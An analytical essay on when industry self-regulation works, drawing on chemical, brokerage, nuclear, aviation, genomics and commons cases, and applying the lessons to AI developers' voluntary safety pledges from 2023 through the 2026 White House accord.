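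The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution prevention to relations with a plant's neighbours. King and Lenox point out that the codes prescribed practices but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

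Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for INPO. King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They first added up each plant's emissions, counting the more poisonous chemicals more heavily:

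weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds emitted ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental spill that a company has to report. It is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of the former counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. For each plant, King and Lenox then estimated the normal emissions for its size and line of business, and subtracted them from its actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than its peers.

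Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to start out dirtier than their peers and then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they advised caution about saying the programme made things worse, but they found no sign that it helped.

The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully claim large reductions. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

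The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, found these results hard to interpret. Companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their pollution. Few companies joined or left during the study, so it was hard to see what membership changed. King and Lenox had also relied partly on plants' own reports of changes in output, which were unreliable because a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

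Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that would push a company to join Responsible Care but would not directly affect the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join, and its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect emissions in Louisiana, so if plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner or dirtier, membership is the likely cause. This assumes that Dow does not use what it learns in New Jersey at its Louisiana plant. If it did, the method would tend to make Responsible Care look better than it was.

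Their final estimate, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It implies that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In an earlier version, the increase was 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations and absent in others, so the exact size is uncertain, but neither version shows an average reduction. King and Lenox suggest that membership could do harm by giving a company a respectable label, which may relieve it of outside pressure to improve.

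The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of this effect is uncertain too. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies therefore had more reason to follow the advice on preventing accidents, even though nobody checked.

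The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis in the industry, but that this harm shrank once the companies had formed a self-regulatory body. Protecting the industry's reputation was one of the main reasons for creating Responsible Care, so its founders could regard it as a success even if members did not pollute less.

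### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that it would bring in independent auditors. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He argues that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

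The checks alone seem to have had little effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares members' plants with others before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. It covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same years and finds no significant effect on accidents.

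The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress. They did not limit its emissions, so a company could pass while polluting as much as before. American law had also come to require much of what the programme did, so certification added less. Confirming that an AI developer has followed its own safety framework could have just as little effect if the framework is weak.

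### Why brokers have to obey FINRA

Stockbrokers compete fiercely, but their industry body, FINRA, polices them closely. The AI companies want to copy this body. FINRA inspects brokerage firms and can fine or expel them, and it can ban individuals from the industry. Nearly all brokerage firms must be members, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

US securities brokers could once choose whether to join a self-regulatory association. A 1938 law let them form such associations under government supervision, and the following year they set up the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's main predecessor. Members gave one another discounts that they had to refuse to outsiders, so most firms found it worth joining. Some stayed out despite this strong commercial incentive, and from the mid-1960s the Securities and Exchange Commission had to regulate them itself. In 1983 Congress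 required them to join.

The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the commission had a chance to review the decision.

Brokers' self-regulation has needed government supervision. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This widened the gap between buying and selling prices, from which the dealers profited. The dealers' association owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police it. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the association had failed to enforce its rules and had let the dealers influence it too much. The association agreed to spend $100 million on improving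 its oversight. FINRA took over its work in 2007.

### Does the record of nuclear power and aviation apply to AI?

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about industry consortia. They argue that consortia have been key to making nuclear power and aviation safer, and that similar bodies could use AI developers' expertise and resources to deal with new risks without overburdening the companies. They derive eight lessons from the two industries, which lead to five recommendations for consortia and two for national regulators. The AI consortia they consider include the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023, and a group convened by the American government's AI Safety Institute.

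Expertise is a convincing reason to have competing AI companies review one another's safety. Reviewers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) were useful because they ran nuclear plants themselves, and few people outside the leading AI companies have trained a frontier model.

The choice of industries is easier to challenge. Nuclear power and aviation are two of the best examples of companies cooperating on safety, and Responsible Care would have supported a gloomier conclusion. The first two also had strong regulators. The NRC could close a plant and the FAA could ground an airline, whereas no American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that scholars of government oversight of AI often treat these two agencies as possible blueprints. Simpson and colleagues also make recommendations to regulators, so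 they presumably do not expect consortia to manage alone.

AI developers also compete with one another more than electricity monopolies do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, describes an "existential race" for market share among the developers that distorts what they spend their research money on, though Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the subject. Airlines are a more encouraging precedent, since they cooperate on safety while competing for passengers. But an airline gives away little of commercial value when it reports a near miss, whereas an AI developer that explains how its model got round a safeguard might reveal how the model works or help someone get round the safeguard again.

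Trout also expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the whole industry. If developers believe this, they have the same reason to watch each other that the nuclear companies had. However, the nuclear companies founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, and the airlines and chemical companies also didn't act until after a disaster.

Finally, nuclear plants and airliners stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident remains useful for years. AI developers replace their models within months, and a fix for one model may not work on the next. Aircraft crashes are also easy to identify, and pilots have a fairly good idea of what counts as a near miss, but it is much less clear what an AI developer should count as one.

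## What separates the bodies that worked from those that did not?

A brokerage firm that defies FINRA can lose its business, whereas a chemical company that neglected Responsible Care lost nothing. Yet laboratories around the world use the standard genomic file formats, even though nobody punishes those that don't. To explain why some bodies worked, we therefore have to consider how burdensome a rule is to follow as well as what happens to those who ignore it.

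### What a member stands to lose

Suppose that a member of a voluntary body follows a rule when

p × L ≥ C

Here p is the chance that someone catches the member breaking the rule, L is what the member would then lose, and C is what it would give up by complying.

Suppose a laboratory must release its data immediately. A rival might use the data to publish first, and the laboratory values the credit it could lose at $50,000. If the laboratory is caught hiding the data, its funder can refuse to renew a $2 million grant. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the laboratory's expected loss from hiding the data is 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000, four times what it would save. Releasing the data is the better choice unless the chance of detection falls below 2.5 per cent.

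Suppose an industry body requires a month of safety tests before each launch, and the delay costs a member company $100 million in sales. The body's only penalty is expulsion, which would cost the company $5 million in goodwill. Even if the body is certain to find out (p = 1), the company saves $100 million by skipping the tests and loses only $5 million, so it skips them. More inspectors would not help, because p cannot rise above 1. The body would have to make membership 20 times as valuable, or cut the tests from a month to about a day and a half.

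L has limits. A member can always leave, so a purely voluntary body can never take away more than membership is worth. Courts can take more, but Trout discusses companies that are "judgment-proof", meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, larger damages do not deter it any further.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty. The NIH often did not penalize researchers who had found and corrected their own breaches of its data rules. If the invented laboratory's funder withdrew the grant in only one case in five, the expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $40,000, and the laboratory would do better to hide its data.

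The model leaves out many of the ways a body can influence its members. King and Lenox contrast economists, many of whom expect a body without penalties to fail, with scholars who think it can embarrass its worst performers, give members new values and spread good practice. We could fit all of this into the formula by counting embarrassment as a loss and pride as a benefit, but we could then use the model to explain any outcome after the fact. It is more useful to count only gains and losses that an outsider could observe.

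### Seven conditions that favour compliance

A gatekeeper raises L. If a major customer would drop the invented company for skipping its tests, the company could lose far more than $100 million without breaking any law. A legal backstop can also raise L, and it applies even to companies that leave the body or never joined.

Compliance that outsiders can see raises p. So does a precise rule, meaning one where two people looking at the same conduct would agree on whether it was a breach. If the rule is vague, a company can admit what it did and still deny that it broke it.

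A benefit to the member offsets C. If the tests usually found faults that would cost $110 million to fix after launch, the company would run them even if no rule required it.

A shared reputation means that outsiders blame every member for one member's failure. Suppose the industry has ten companies and a bad accident would cost each of them $1 billion. One company can run tests that cut the chance of an accident by two percentage points, but the delay would cost it $100 million. The tests would save the industry an expected 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million, but the company's share of that is only $20 million. It would therefore rather skip the tests, and the other nine have good reason to stop it from doing so. A shared reputation thus gives companies a motive to set up a body with real penalties, but it may not make them obey a body that has none.

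Having few participants changes this calculation. If only two companies shared the same $10 billion loss, each would save $100 million by testing, just enough to cover the cost of the delay. Members of a small group can also watch each other more easily. King and Lenox make the related point that a large firm like Du Pont has such a big stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it may benefit from joining even if smaller firms do nothing.

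American nuclear operators share financial risk as well as a reputation. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, notes that the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, in effect makes them insure one another. An accident at one company's plant can therefore directly cost the others money.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the seven conditions to ten rules. The ratings are rough judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range. A case is a poor fit if most people complied even though they had little to lose by breaking the rule.

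| Rule | Gatekeeper | Legal backstop | Outsiders can see | Precise | Benefits the member | Shared reputation | Few participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily release of human DNA data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some data came late, but nearly all came well before publication |
| Genomic file formats | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Laboratories around the world adopted them |
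| 1974 pause on some DNA experiments (poor fit) | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | There were no known violations |
| Trial registration from 2005 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Registrations jumped, but companies often left out the main outcome |
| 2015 statement on germline editing (poor fit) | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Almost everyone complied, but one scientist did not |
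| Screening of DNA orders | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Most sellers in one test shipped material they should have caught |
| INPO's nuclear inspections | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plants became much more reliable |
| CAST's airline safety measures | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fatal accidents became much rarer |
| Responsible Care on pollution | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Members improved no faster than non-members |
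| Responsible Care on accidents | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Members probably had fewer accidents |

Shared reputation explains the least about which bodies worked, because it was present in nearly every case. Having few participants does not seem decisive either. There are only a few leading DNA sellers, but the medical journals changed the behaviour of a large and scattered industry.

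The most useful comparisons are within a single body, where the incentive can differ while most other things stay the same. Far more differs between, say, a genome laboratory and a nuclear plant. Responsible Care covered both pollution and accidents, with the same companies and no penalties for either, but members seem to have improved only on accidents, where they stood to gain. Similarly, the medical editors could get trials registered but could not get results published, and companies kept many of their results to themselves.

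The 1974 pause fits the conditions poorly but fits the model better. It covered a few experiments for a few months, so C was small. The 14-day limit on embryo research also barely restricted scientists until they could keep embryos alive for nearly that long, and their society then relaxed it. Most geneticists had no plans to edit a patient's embryo in 2015, so they had to give up little to comply with the statement. It did not stop He Jiankui, who presumably expected to gain a great deal from being first. A high rate of compliance can therefore be misleading, because it may come mostly from people who never wanted to do what the rule forbids.

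### Lessons from forests and fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Some communities overuse these resources, but many others have managed them well for long periods, as Ostrom noted in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000). Many earlier theorists had expected users to ruin such resources unless a government or private owner took control. In 1990 Ostrom proposed eight design principles that seemed to explain why some communities succeeded, including clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small and grow with the offence.

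*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles on 77 cases, including failures, though not every case had information on every principle. Someone monitored the users in 32 of 35 successful cases, but also in 10 of 28 failures. The monitors' accountability was more strongly linked to success. They were users themselves, or accountable to the users, in 27 of 29 successes and only one of nine failures. Graduated penalties had a weaker link with success, appearing in 13 of 17 successes and 7 of 19 failures.

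This seems to contradict King and Lenox, who suggested that industries may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties. The difference is probably who suffers from a breach. Villagers lose timber and firewood when a neighbour cuts too much, so they want strict guards. In one Nepalese forest that Cox and colleagues describe, households paid for two guards and supervised them. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

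A monitor can be an insider or an outsider, but should answer to people whom a breach would harm. A chemical company loses little when a competitor pollutes a river, unless the public finds out. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can therefore help its members by improving the industry's image rather than its conduct. The Nasdaq dealers had even less reason to be strict, since they profited from the pricing habits their own association was supposed to police. INPO's reviewers are insiders too, but an accident at the plant they inspect would hurt their own employers.

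The seven conditions leave out one of Ostrom's principles, that most people who live under the rules should be able to help change them. They could do so in 20 of 26 successes and 7 of 23 failures. King also thinks that effective industry programmes include a forum for discussing and creating rules, according to the Tuck School of Business. Revising the rules can stop C from growing out of proportion to the danger. For example, the NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines as fears about the research faded.

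The evidence from villages applies only partly to companies. Several studies in the review found that cooperation was weaker where users had closer ties to towns and markets, perhaps because they depended less on the shared resource. Competing companies are an extreme case of such market ties. Cox and colleagues did not examine large systems and were unsure whether the principles would apply to them.

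Genome data also differ from a forest because they are not depleted by use, so the problem is to get people to contribute. Contreras nevertheless applied Ostrom's framework to the Bermuda Principles and their successors. In that account, rule-makers had to weigh faster science and fewer patents against the privacy of research participants and the producers' wish to publish first. Contreras calls the principles "private ordering", a term that covers rules whether or not anyone can enforce them. Lee, in *Contracting to Preserve Open Science*, applies the term to funders that support research only if the recipients make any patented inventions widely available for non-commercial research. A show of hands in Bermuda and a grant contract can both be private ordering, but only the contract adds much to L.

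### How far to trust the pattern

Most of this evidence comes from famous successes. Ostrom drew the design principles largely from institutions that had already lasted, and scholars study INPO and the Bermuda Principles because they seem to have worked. Failures are harder to find. King and Lenox could measure Responsible Care's effect on pollution only because American law required factories to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Other programmes may have kept good reputations because nobody could check their results.

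Industries that regulate themselves are also unusual. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. A bad shared reputation is thus part of the reason these bodies exist. Comparing them cannot show how much such a reputation helps, because almost all of them have one.

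Members of a voluntary body differ from non-members before they join. Only 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical companies were in Responsible Care in 1990. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if they were large, made mostly chemicals, were well known (measured by whether business students recognised their names) or polluted more than their peers. Some of the heavier polluters may have wanted help, but others may have wanted to protect themselves, since a company accused of negligence can reply that it follows the industry's code.

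King and Lenox's comparison of members and non-members may understate what Responsible Care achieved. After 1990, non-members began to cut their emissions faster, while members continued at much the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it contributed to the non-members' faster cuts, which make the programme look less effective in the comparison.

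Several conditions usually occur together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) re-examined 69 of the cases in the earlier review, using an 11-principle version of Ostrom's list. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 principles, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. The paper concluded that success requires clusters of principles and that the presence or absence of any one reveals very little. Only 27 cases had complete information, which limits confidence in this conclusion.

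The ten cases in the table are fewer and more varied. Seven conditions can combine in 128 ways even if each is simply present or absent, so ten cases can cover only a small fraction of the combinations. INPO had all seven at least in part, so its record cannot show which of them mattered.

Law often accompanied the voluntary rules, so nobody can know how well members would have behaved without government pressure. According to the National Academies, the NRC was studying how utilities organised and managed their plants and considering stricter regulation in the early 1980s, while the nuclear industry was building up INPO. The NIH took little more than a year to replace the Asilomar advice with guidelines that bound its grantees, and the FAA turned some of CAST's recommendations into law.

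Strict checks can also be a result of poor outcomes rather than a cause. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 Indian forests in which those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Industries tend to tighten their checks after a disaster or scandal, so strict checks may look less effective than they are.

*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, provides one piece of evidence for the model. It identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, meaning that each company could gain by leaving the effort to others, six years before King and Lenox published their emissions results. An explanation that anticipates a result deserves more trust than one fitted to it afterwards.

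### Which conditions look necessary

A burdensome rule seems to need two things to last. Someone, such as a gatekeeper or a government, must be able to impose a loss greater than the burden of complying. Someone who would be harmed by a breach, or who answers to those who would be, must also be able to detect it. We can be fairly confident that both are necessary, because this conclusion rests on the comparisons within Responsible Care and the journals' policy as well as on the model.

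Neither is needed if the benefits of complying outweigh the burden, as with file formats. A body can seldom create such benefits, but it can start with rules that already have them.

A precise rule is close to necessary, since nobody can detect a breach of a rule that allows almost anything. But precision is not enough, because a precise rule can still require very little. Few participants and a shared reputation probably help a body get started, but the DNA sellers had both and still could not assure outsiders that the industry was screening properly.

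It is much less certain whether competing companies need a legal backstop. The genome laboratories did without one, but INPO and the airlines had strong regulators, and some brokers stayed out of their association until Congress made them join. The medical journals come closest to an exception, but they could not make companies publish their results. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a talk by a former head of INPO, is subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King says that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

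A private gatekeeper might in principle take the place of the law. But INPO's gatekeeper, an insurer, is not a clear example, because its power over nuclear plants comes partly from a federal rule that they must be insured.

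## Have AI companies kept their joint safety promises so far?

AI developers have been making joint safety promises since July 2023. Researchers have scored two sets, one made to the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most signatories could point to something they had done, but many promises were so vague that nobody could tell whether a company had broken them. Six companies signed a further accord in September 2026 but did not agree on any deadlines until December.

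### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit that focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a six-member board, with one person from each company. Most members work in policy or public affairs, whereas senior executives of the nuclear companies sit on INPO's board.

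To join the Forum, a company has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum can therefore turn away a careless applicant, but it has much less power over existing members. The annual report describes no inspections, scores or penalties, and a member that left would lose little beyond some influence and access to the information members share.

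The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. This is a small fraction of INPO's budget, though INPO had plants to inspect and the Forum mostly writes guidance.

The Forum has four working groups, on biology, cyberattacks, model security and safety frameworks. In May 2025, the biology group published a brief on how capable a model has to be before a developer should test it further or strengthen its safeguards. The Forum saw an industry consensus emerging on this point. The frameworks group has produced reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. Members have also signed an agreement to share information about threats, and the Forum has suggested which test results they should publish and which they should share only among experts.

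The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that the four founders and several philanthropists paid for. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One result is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. A model that answers them well might help someone do dangerous experiments. Developers, regulators and academics can all use the test instead of writing their own, so it may spread without enforcement, for the same reason that genomic file formats did.

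### What companies promised the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including all six that later belonged to the Forum, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to "red-team" their models by having testers inside and outside the company attack them to find weaknesses. They also promised to share information about dangers, protect their models' weights from theft, reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

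These promises covered less than they appeared to. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that never caught up with GPT-4 could therefore sign and have very few obligations. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

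In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, whether it reported their limitations, and whether it gave only staff who needed it access to the weights. A company got a point if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the question described. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

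The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. This doesn't show that the Forum improved them, because it admits only companies that can document a record of safety, and those companies would probably have scored well anyway. They had also been among the first to sign.

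The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, or eight of a possible 48 points in total. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points. Some of the eleven largely do not develop models and had little to protect, which is one reason Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for different kinds of company.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves, so the low score is weak evidence of poor security. But it does mean that the public cannot check this promise, which is one of the most important because a company cannot recall stolen weights, just as it cannot recall an open-weight model. A company could at least confirm that it has a programme to detect disloyal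 employees without explaining how it works.

The scoring was generous in other ways. One question was whether a company "takes steps" to advance privacy, and another was whether it supports research on society's greatest challenges. Nearly any large technology company could satisfy both by citing a press release. A company's total score therefore combines serious precautions with activities it would have publicized anyway.

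### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

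Twelve of the twenty published a framework, so eight apparently missed the deadline. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

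These figures are very low, but the standard was high. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. They all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the framework they used as a benchmark. Other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. The grades also cover only what companies wrote, and a company might take more or less care than its framework requires.

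A more persuasive finding is that a company could have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, just by copying the best provision on each subject from its competitors. Each of those provisions had already been put in writing by at least one developer. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used the same kind of comparison against Merck and Novartis.

The gap was widest on governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would have scored 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Companies could close this gap without any new science. Seven of the twelve described no role for internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and eight companies did not mention one.

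Stelling and colleagues also found that much of the language would be hard to hold a company to. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that had promised only to consider a pause could release a model that was very good at helping people make weapons, and say that it had considered one. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

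Several companies judge their own model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible. This is partly reasonable, because a model adds little danger if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. Some companies have also weakened their frameworks without explaining why. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy as it learns more about its models, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from backsliding unless the company explains the change.

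In the best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise, 60 British parliamentarians said in August 2025 that Google had violated its commitment to be open about its testing. Google had released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March but did not publish safety information about it until some weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The Seoul text called for "public transparency" but did not say how soon after a release a company had to provide it, so both sides could defend their position.

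### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 came largely from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, then sent round a draft before the chief executives met Trump for lunch. The other companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

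Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Both companies had signed the earlier commitments and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in 2025. The accord's membership therefore differs from that of the Forum, the industry's own safety body, which did not include Nvidia or xAI in 2025.

The document's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording of its four layers of control. The first and most detailed layer calls for "robust internal controls" during training and after release, covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The internal team and the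 external auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. The board committee receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But the accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates.

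In October the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to oversee the accord. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

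The dates come from a 3 December meeting between the task force and the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether it is complying.

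The deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can check them more easily than they can check whether a company has "robust" controls. The commitments are still fairly undemanding, since each company can choose its own minimum standards and has promised only to try to hold the board meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. A company could therefore honour the commitment by hiring a firm on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything.

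Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future pledges, and the accord mostly does not follow them. They wanted precise commitments, but the accord does not define "robust" controls. They wanted commitments that fit each type of company, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same four commitments as OpenAI. They also wanted the public to be able to check compliance, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing, but under the accord the auditors report to the company's board.

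The companies have continued to sign joint pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland two months earlier. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, quotes their aim of "a human-centred approach" to AI. That aim is as vague as many of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.

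### Promises by Chinese companies

Chinese developers have made similar promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures, and support research into the risks of advanced AI. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, had already signed the Seoul commitments.

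The Chinese text overlaps heavily with the American and Seoul promises, which suggests that developers in both countries broadly agree on what a responsible company should do. But unlike the Seoul companies, the Chinese signatories did not promise to publish a framework with thresholds, so outsiders have less to check them against.

The commitments are also less voluntary for Chinese companies than for American ones. Government ministries guided the creation of the alliance, and a state research institute runs its secretariat. Since 2023, Chinese law has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though officials have focused largely on political content. A Chinese company that ignored the commitments would risk displeasing a government that can keep its products off the market. None of the American signatories faces a comparable threat from the US government.

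### Did the promises change what companies did?

The strongest argument for the promises is that lawmakers later built on them. When the companies signed in Seoul, a few of them had invented safety frameworks for themselves. About 20 months later, California began requiring large developers to publish one. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice whose signatories must give regulators a safety framework. The White House commitments of 2023 were "designed to advance" a legal regime for AI, and the signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The biologists' advice from Asilomar similarly became binding on NIH grantees within 16 months.

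The frameworks' weaknesses carry over into the law too. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate, because promising to pause at a definite threshold carries a legal risk that promising to "consider" a pause avoids.

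There is also some evidence that the Seoul promise itself changed behaviour. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The medical editors' deadline had a similar effect in 2005, but the editors could refuse a company's papers, whereas the AI companies risked only some embarrassment in Paris. That risk was apparently enough to get most signatories to write a document, but writing one is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

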